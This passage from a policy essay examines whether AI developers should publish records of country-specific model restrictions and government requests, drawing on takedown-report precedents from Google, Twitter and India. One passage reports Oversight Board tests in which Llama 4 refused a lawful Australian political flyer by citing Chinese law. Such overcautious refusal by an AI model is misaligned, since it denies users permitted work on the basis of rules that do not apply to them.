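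Cost is the most serious objection for small developers. A company of twenty people that adapts a downloaded model has no compliance department, while OpenAI or Google can hire one and may benefit if the paperwork drives smaller rivals away. The Coalition for Government Procurement similarly predicts that the American contract clause will lead to fewer bidders and higher prices. One company that declined to take part in Wan and colleagues' index said its team was too busy to prepare a report.

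A developer's size doesn't determine how much it discloses, though. AI21 Labs and Writer are far smaller than Google or OpenAI, but scored well above both on the index. They sell mainly to businesses, which may demand more documentation than the public does, so their scores don't prove that openness takes little effort. But the record needs only one entry for each deliberate rule, which limits the work for a developer with few of them.

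Testing costs more than writing the list, but less than one might fear. The 2,400 replies in the invented tests would come to less than 20 euros at the cost per reply that Lipphardt and colleagues reported, though translation, checking and salaries would add far more. A fair rule could require every developer to list its deliberate variations, but require extensive testing only from those with many users or with public bodies as customers. Similarly, the Coalition suggests that the contract clause exempt AI tools that a contractor uses only incidentally.

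### Telling only auditors or regulators

Most of these secrets would be safe if developers showed them only to people bound to keep them confidential. An auditor could read the filter's trigger phrases, the operators' prompts and the French court orders without revealing them to abusers, competitors or gossips. She could also check whether the record is complete, which no outsider can do. She could detect unauthorised changes to a prompt, which happened twice at xAI, by comparing the prompt in use with the approved one.

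Companies' reports under the EU's code of practice must already include the system prompt and list the topics on which they intend a model to refuse, according to the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. That list resembles a record of variations, but the code doesn't require companies to give a reason for each topic or name the countries where the refusal applies. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), which proposed that developers regularly publish reports, also distinguished publishing information from giving it only to governments or other companies.

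The public would have to trust that the auditor had asked the right questions, had seen the real system and would speak up about any problem. If the developer paid her, people would also have to trust that she wasn't withholding criticism to win another contract. Confidential reports to a regulator are least useful when a government asked for the restriction. The Thai ministry in the invented entry already knows about the rule, and the people affected would learn nothing from another private report to a Thai authority.

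Secrecy also makes it hard to know what to complain about. Klyman notes that a developer may agree on different restrictions with business customers in unpublished contracts. The developer and those customers then know what the model is allowed to do, but regulators and the public may be mistaken about it.

Auditors are therefore more useful as a check on the public record than as a replacement for it. The developer could publish the entries, the test results and rounded counts, and show the prompts, trigger phrases and individual orders only to the auditor. The auditor would then publish a statement of what she examined, who paid her and whether she found any rule missing from the record. Readers would still rely on her judgement, but on a much narrower question.

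### Should developers avoid variation altogether?

Some of this work would be unnecessary if a developer's models behaved the same way for everyone. A single rule is easy to explain and easier to audit, because any difference between Bangkok and Melbourne would be a fault. It also treats people equally, since a Thai student would get the same help with a political argument as an Australian one, and no government could obtain a special version. OpenAI accepts part of this view, promising in its localisation policy that the substance and balance of facts in ChatGPT will stay the same everywhere.

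Choosing the rule is difficult. If the developer applied the strictest law everywhere, the user in Melbourne would lose her flyer because of a Thai law she has no vote on. Klyman describes the same problem for cloud companies that offer models from several developers. To satisfy every developer with one policy, a cloud company would have to apply the most restrictive rule in each category to every model. Applying the strictest of the world's speech laws everywhere would allow little political criticism for anyone.

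The most permissive rule would serve users in Melbourne well, but users in Bangkok might lose the service or be given, without warning, a flyer that could send them to prison. For sexualised images of real people, that rule would harm victims in countries that had tried to protect them. If the developer instead used the standards of its home country, an American company would apply American rules on hate speech in Germany, while a Chinese company might apply China's rules abroad. Klyman found that the policies of Baidu and DeepSeek forbid users to generate content that subverts state power or undermines national unity.

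The same wording can also produce different behaviour. All 30 policies Klyman studied prohibit content that breaks the law, but the same rule permits different things in Bangkok and Melbourne. A model may also apply the wrong country's law. In the Oversight Board's tests, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused an Australian request for a flyer against Xi Jinping on the grounds that such material might be illegal in some jurisdictions, including China. Whether or not that was the real reason, the user was subject to Australian law.

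A uniform policy would not remove the need for tests either. Grok 4 Fast wrote every critical flyer and limerick the Board requested, but it refused 89% of requests to justify or satirise violence against the authorities of restrictive countries, compared with 61% for permissive ones. Someone who trusted a promise of uniform behaviour would have had no reason to look for that gap.

Uniformity makes more sense as a default than as an absolute rule. A model should give every adult the same facts and the same lawful political criticism, and a developer should have to explain any exception in its record. Tenancy advice, school lessons and protections for children can reasonably differ. If a developer makes few exceptions for political speech, that part of its record will be short, and the adult in Bangkok will more easily find the one that affects her.

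## Does disclosure help or hurt when governments apply pressure?

If a developer published an entry like the invented one about the Thai king, anyone could see that a Thai ministry had asked for the restriction. The publicity might persuade the ministry to withdraw its request, but it might also lead the ministry to threaten the developer's staff in Bangkok or make its next request by telephone. Search and social media companies have published figures on government requests since about 2010, so their experience provides some evidence for testing these predictions.

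### Which kinds of pressure leave a document

A developer can prove what a government asked for only if someone wrote the request down. The table lists the five types of intervention from the Global Network Initiative's policy brief and adds what a government or company could publish about each.

| Type | What it covers | Example | What somebody could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard governance | Binding laws, regulations and court orders | China licenses models before developers may release them | The law or order, unless a secrecy rule covers it |
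| Soft governance | Non-binding standards, guidelines and principles | Singapore offers voluntary tests for responsible AI | The guidance and any commitment a company signs |
| Investment | Public money, and incentives for private money | India funds translation tools for its local languages | Budgets and grant conditions |
| Procurement and use | Conditions that governments set as customers | The US government wants models free of "top-down ideological bias" | The tender and the contract, perhaps with parts blacked out |
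| Diffuse and informal influence | Policies with side effects on AI, and persuasion or threats outside any formal process | An attorney general in Missouri threatened to investigate AI companies over alleged political bias | A public letter or speech; after a private conversation, often nothing |

The chatbot that the UAE government wanted would fall under procurement, so a contract might mention its political line.

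Voluntary government frameworks can be as hard for the public to inspect as private deals, even when a written text exists. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) includes a letter of 7 August asking the US Commerce Department for the text of a voluntary framework for government review of the most advanced AI models before release. An official had said the framework was finished. Less than four weeks after the letter, Protect Democracy (2026) was in federal court over its requests.

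Informal influence is the hardest type to disclose. It includes "jawboning", in which officials threaten a company with regulation or lost benefits to make it change its model. The official in Missouri made his threat openly, but a threat made over lunch leaves no record unless the company writes it down. The Global Network Initiative advises companies to keep records of government interventions and to decide in advance how they will respond when a government gives no written directive.

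Some informal requests are harmless or useful, such as those behind the safety commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies and Britain's agreement with developers to test their models before release. A public record should include such requests without implying that the developer gave in to a censor.

Governments can also influence a model without asking its developer for anything. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* summarises a study in *Nature* of state-coordinated media in training data. Chatbots gave more favourable answers about China when the researchers asked in Chinese than in English, and similar patterns appeared across 37 countries. In such a case there is no government request to disclose, so the developer can publish only test results.

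### Sixteen requests for information

In 2026 the Oversight Board asked governments whether they had tried to influence chatbots. *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026) describes the results. Asare-Kyei is a member of the Board, which Meta created and funded, though Meta had no role in this research.

The Board sent freedom-of-information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK. It picked countries partly from social media companies' reports, on the assumption that governments that often ask those companies for removals or user data might also approach AI developers. It asked whether each agency had contacted developers to do any of four things:

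- obtain users' prompts, or combined data about prompts
- obtain the answers that models gave to users
- ask for a model to produce, or not produce, specific information
- ask for a model to reflect or promote certain opinions, or to avoid certain perspectives or factual claims.

It also asked for the legal basis or policy behind any such contact, along with data and examples. None of the agencies supplied the information.

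| Agency | Response |
|---|---|
| All six agencies in Brazil; Germany's Federal Network Agency; three Indian ministries; Britain's Home Office and its communications regulator, Ofcom | Did not have the information or a relevant policy |
| Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Answering would cost too much; no reply after the Board narrowed the request |
| London's Metropolitan Police | No relevant policy; would not confirm or deny holding the rest, citing national security and criminal investigations among other reasons |
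| India's Election Commission | Commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property; refused again on appeal |
| South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies | No formal response |

Twelve of the 16 agencies said in effect that they had nothing to hand over. That may well be true, since some may never have contacted an AI developer. But freedom-of-information laws generally cover only records, and a phone call to a developer may leave none. A different agency might also have made the request to the developer. The 12 replies are therefore weak evidence that nobody applied pressure.

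The refusals are weak evidence too. Police forces refuse to confirm or deny that they hold records so that their answer is the same whether or not they do. The Election Commission's reply is more suggestive, because an agency has little reason to cite trade secrets if it holds no records, though it may cite an exemption without searching first. Any records the commission does hold could also concern users' data rather than what chatbots say about elections.

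The companies' figures don't fill the gap. Anthropic reported receiving no government requests between January and June 2025, but its three categories of request, like OpenAI's, cover only demands for customer data.

### Why publication might protect users

Publishing government requests makes improper ones riskier for the officials who make them. An official who asks a developer to go easy on a particular businessman has little to fear if only the developer knows. If the developer publishes every request, the official has to expect questions from journalists and the businessman's rivals.

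Disclosure also gives the developer a reason to refuse. An employee who turns down a ministry may seem defiant. But if head office publishes all requests, the employee can politely explain that this one will be published too, and the ministry may decide that the request isn't so important. This works only if the developer has committed to publishing beforehand and makes no exceptions, because an official who hears of one exception will ask for another.

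OpenAI already has part of such a rule. Its policy on government requests, which took effect in January, requires demands to remove or restrict content to arrive in writing, from an official government email address, with a clear legal basis (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI then considers its own rules, the legal basis and the effect on users' human rights. Because an official must sign the request and name a law, the policy should discourage some weaker requests.

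The policy leaves gaps, though. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish these demands or explain what its staff should do if an official phones. The official must also identify "the content at issue", which is easier in a demand about a shared custom version of ChatGPT than in a request for milder answers about a king. OpenAI tells users before giving a government their data, unless the law forbids it or there are exceptional circumstances, such as danger to somebody, but it only reserves the right to tell them when a government wants content restricted.

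The Oversight Board's call for disclosure covers government requests at every stage, including training, fine-tuning and any review before release. The early stages matter because a government that gets the changes it wants before launch doesn't need to send a removal demand later.

Finally, courts and the press can respond only to what they know about. Without the invented entry, a Thai lawyer challenging the ministry would have only a few odd refusals to show a judge.

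### Why publication might backfire

Other governments can use a published concession to decide what to ask for. If a developer lists a restriction for Thailand, another government whose head of state is sensitive to criticism can cite that entry and ask for the same. The developer can no longer claim that the restriction is technically impossible or against its principles.

This objection is weaker for restrictions that anyone can see, because a foreign official can ask ChatGPT for a flyer from Bangkok and read the notice. The objection is stronger for subtle changes in tone, which outsiders may never detect. The developer can also publish the requests it refused, so that governments learn what they can't get as well as what they can.

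Retaliation is a more serious worry. A government can arrest local staff, impose fines or block the service. The people who decide to publish usually work somewhere safer than the people who would suffer for it. If the government blocks the service, users there lose an imperfect chatbot and may be left with a state-controlled one.

Publishing government requests may also lead officials to make them less visibly. An official who does not want letters to appear in a public record can telephone instead, or ask an investor to raise the matter. The record would then show fewer requests even though the pressure continued.

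Notices can frighten the people they are meant to inform. In a 2019 study, Jon Penney surveyed 1,296 people about imagined situations in which they or a friend received a takedown notice. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021), which describes the study in a list of research on takedowns, says the results offer unsettling indications of a chilling effect. A notice that mentions prison might likewise stop someone in Bangkok from asking any questions about the king, even legal ones.

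### What removal reports have and haven't changed

Google's reports on government removal requests are the most detailed precedent. According to Maynard's *Government Requests to Remove Content from Google*, the data since 2019 cover 160 countries and 42 products. For each request, they list the kind of body that made it, such as a court or the police, and the stated reason, such as defamation or criticism of the government. They also separate items that Google removed on legal grounds from those it removed under its own policies. Maynard helped write the reports' section on Greater China for ten years.

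The Oversight Board used this detail in companies' reports to decide where to send its 16 requests. AI developers publish nothing similar, so researchers studying government pressure on chatbots have to guess about it from pressure on YouTube.

It is much harder to show that the reports restrain governments. Twitter reported 46 government takedown requests for all of 2012 (Sottek, 2013, *Twitter's 2012 transparency report reveals many DMCA takedown requests, few from government*). In the second half of 2021 alone, it reported 47,572 legal demands, though that figure also includes demands from private lawyers. Requests to Google grew over roughly the same decade.

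These figures rule out the most optimistic view, that governments would stop asking once the public could count their requests. They don't show that publication encouraged governments to copy one another. Requests would probably have grown anyway, because over the same years far more people joined social media and governments passed new laws about it. Without figures from similar companies that kept their requests secret, nobody can tell whether publication sped up the growth or slowed it.

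Developers would most like to know whether officials ask for less when companies publish their requests, but most research on takedowns addresses other questions. Another experiment in the Stanford centre's list tested a system in which people could pay a deposit to challenge the removal of their material, which the platform repaid if they won. The results suggested that this would discourage platforms from removing too much. Penney studied how users react. Neither study measured how officials respond when their requests are published.

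Researchers could test whether disclosure helps or hurts by comparing countries before and after a company began publishing their governments' requests, with countries the company added later as a control group. AI developers could make such a study possible by keeping records now, even if they don't yet publish them.

Early reports also left out some removals that governments wanted. Motherboard reported that in one six-month period, Twitter deleted 183 tweets in Turkey because of government requests and complied with only 30% of the requests it received. Those figures excluded posts that Twitter removed under its own rules, even if a government had wanted them gone.

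The company later closed part of this gap. Twitter's *Providing more transparency into legal requests to remove content* announced that the company would also report legal requests that led it to remove posts under its terms of service. Developers should do the same from the start. If a ministry persuades OpenAI that criticism of the king breaks its own harassment policy, OpenAI should still name the ministry in its record.

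The Turkish figures show that a company can refuse most of a government's requests and publish the fact. But Turkey also blocked all of Twitter for about two weeks in March 2014, after the company failed to remove posts that courts wanted removed. The government was punishing non-compliance, and there is no sign that it objected to the statistics. A developer that fears retaliation therefore has more reason to worry about refusing than about publishing, although publishing a refusal may make it harder for a government to ignore.

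### India's confidential orders

Some laws forbid companies from publishing the government requests they receive. Under Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act, the government can order platforms to block material on grounds such as national security and public order. Rule 16 of the blocking rules makes these orders confidential. According to Verfassungsblog, the government often cites the rule when the owners of blocked material ask to see the orders.

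In a February 2024 statement reproduced by EFF, the digital rights group, X (formerly Twitter) said that the law stopped it from publishing the Indian government's orders to act on specific accounts and posts, but it still disclosed a good deal about them. It said that it could face heavy fines and imprisonment if it refused to comply, that it disagreed with the orders, that it would withhold the material only in India, and that it had told the affected users.

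Journalists then published some of the details that X could not. Newslaundry's *Will withhold accounts but disagree with actions* (2024) reported that the orders of 19 February covered 177 accounts and links across Facebook, Instagram, X, Snapchat and Reddit. The secrecy rule concealed the government's reasons much more effectively than the scale of the orders.

It isn't clear how far Rule 16 binds the companies. In May 2026 the government had X block the account of the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical political movement that was four days old. At a hearing in Delhi, the judge said that platforms ordinarily don't have to hand over a blocking order but may do so voluntarily, according to SFLC.in's *Inherent Flaws in the Procedure for Content Blocking* (2026). SFLC.in, a legal group challenging the rule in India's Supreme Court, argues that it prevents platforms from sharing the details.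 X may be more cautious than the law requires, but few lawyers would advise a client to disclose an order when prison is a possible penalty.

Indian users have also been able to sue because somebody told them about the orders. The Tech Trace's *Second legal challenge filed against MeitY's March 18 order* reports that a single order in March 2026 blocked 12 X accounts and led to at least two court cases.

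Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court seeks Centre's stand on blocking of 'Nehr_Who?' X account* (2026) describes the blocking of an account with about 250,000 followers. According to his petition, the account holder learned of the block on 19 March. He went to court, and on 6 April a judge told the government to identify the offending posts and share the blocking order. The account was back two days later. But the government never handed over the order, and on 27 July a different ministry had the account blocked again. When another judge read the new order, she told the government's lawyer that its contents "are not such that you can't give it to him".

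So notice got the account back, but for less than four months. The benefit was real but modest, and it depended on a court willing to question the government. Other Indian courts have been less willing. In June 2023 the Karnataka High Court dismissed X's challenge to ten blocking orders. It held that the government did not have to notify users if it had notified the platform. *Karnataka High Court Ruling on Content Blocking* (2025) criticises the decision and argues that users should have received notice, a hearing and the reasons.

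The Supreme Court may side with users. In March 2025, two of its judges said provisionally that users should get notice before a removal (Shivam Y., 2025, *Supreme Court Emphasizes the Need for Prior Notice Before Social Media Takedown*). The case was still pending more than a year later.

India also offers some evidence of retaliation. During the farmers' protests, the government threatened to have X's officials arrested, but this was because the company was resisting orders. The closest thing to a punishment for disclosure came in May 2025, when X's government affairs account was withheld the day after X announced new orders. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove the motive. X kept operating in India and kept criticising the orders.

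There may also be some evidence that requests move to other channels. X argues that the Indian government now uses an online portal, Sahyog, to demand removals under a different section of the law, which avoids the safeguards of Section 69A (Tripathi, *HC notice to govt on X plea against content blocking orders*). Officials may prefer a quicker procedure. Avoiding publicity is unlikely to be the main reason, since orders under Section 69A were already confidential. A developer that reported only Section 69A orders would miss the rest, so a record should cover requests through every channel.

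### Britain's secret notices

British law can be stricter than India's. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to remain able to give the authorities access to data. The company may not reveal that the notice exists without a minister's permission.

In February 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received such a notice about encrypted files in its cloud service. Apple didn't confirm this, but it announced that it could no longer offer its strongest cloud encryption to new users in the UK and repeated that it had never built a back door into its products. In April a tribunal rejected the government's request to keep even the basic details of Apple's legal challenge secret.

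These notices concern access to data rather than what chatbots say, but Apple's response would suit a developer in a similar position. Apple told its customers how they would be affected and left them to infer the cause. A developer that couldn't mention an order could still publish that its chatbot no longer answers a certain kind of question in the UK, unless the law prohibited that too. It could instead withdraw the feature, which would be hard to keep secret.

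### Pressure from democracies

The Oversight Board sent its requests to countries that all hold competitive elections, and Missouri's attorney general is elected. Publication can cause trouble with elected governments as well as authoritarian ones.

If OpenAI published an entry disclosing a restriction on what its models say about the Thai king, officials in Washington could read it too. The contract clause that GSA proposed in June would have required contractors to disclose any adaptation to foreign law, and the FTC's chairman has warned companies against applying foreign speech rules to Americans. An agency that disliked the entry could buy from a competitor, which might have the same restriction but not disclose it publicly.

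The US government has shown that it can drop a supplier quickly. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and called the company a national security risk. Within hours, according to The Conversation, OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon instead. The dispute shows how much a developer has to lose by annoying a large customer, but because it was not about foreign law, it isn't evidence that an honest entry about Thailand would lead a company to lose its contracts.

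American law enforcement agencies had already felt held back by Anthropic's published usage policy, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*. The policy restricts surveillance and bars customers from using Anthropic's models to find content for a government to censor. The agencies would have run into those limits even if the policy had not been published, but publishing it also gave the company's critics a text to quote.

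A developer under pressure from both the Thai and US governments might decide that it is safest to report nothing. Governments can avoid creating that incentive by asking about the product they are buying. A restriction that applies only to users in Thailand doesn't affect the model in an American office, so a contractor that reports one should be no worse off than a contractor with nothing to report. An agency has a much better reason to cancel a contract if it later finds that the contractor hid a foreign restriction.

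### Partial measures

A developer that can't safely publish everything can still publish something. The table compares four ways of doing so.

| Measure | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed publication | The full entry, once a fixed period or a secrecy order has ended | It may arrive after the election or protest that it concerned |
| Counts by country | How often a government asks and how often the developer refuses | One request may affect a single answer or a whole subject |
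| A statement that the developer can't disclose something | That a restriction exists | Some laws hide even the existence of an order |
| Copies in an independent archive | The wording of requests, with private details removed | A telephone call leaves nothing to copy |

When a court forbids OpenAI to tell a user about a demand for their data, OpenAI already notifies the user once the order expires. It could also delay disclosure of government requests to change its models' answers. A six-month delay would make little difference for a rule about copyright, but would be far too long for one about election candidates.

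Counts of government requests are easy to publish but also easy to misread. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, lists two removal requests from EU countries for the first half of 2024 in its *Government Information Requests*. The one from Spain concerned a single site and the one from Italy concerned 258. Automattic removed nothing in response to either, which readers can tell only because it published the outcomes as well as the counts. It also briefly describes some recent requests for users' information. If AI developers described government requests to change their models' answers in the same way, readers would often learn more than they would from the totals.

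X's statement about India is a good model for a developer that has to keep an order secret. X named the country and the penalties, and gave its own view. A chatbot could show a shorter notice, such as "We have limited this answer because of a government order that we can't publish," and the user would still know to look elsewhere.

Where the law forbids companies from disclosing an order, some have tried a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret orders, which they stop making when it is no longer true. Anthropic's row of zeros would work similarly if it included requests to change answers, because a change from zero to one would reveal the first such request. But a government might treat the missing statement as an illegal disclosure, so a developer would need legal advice in each country before relying on a canary there.

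Archives are useful mainly to researchers. Google sends copies of certain legal removal notices to Lumen, a database that X has stopped supplying. A developer could send Lumen the formal letters it receives from ministries. It could also write a dated note of any informal request, so that there is at least some record to file.

For the Thai entry, the developer could immediately publish the restriction's subject, country and date, and say that a ministry had requested it. It could withhold the letter and the officials' names until its staff in Bangkok were safe, and an independent auditor could confirm in the meantime that the letter existed. If even the ministry's involvement were too dangerous to mention, the entry could say that the developer had left out who requested the restriction.
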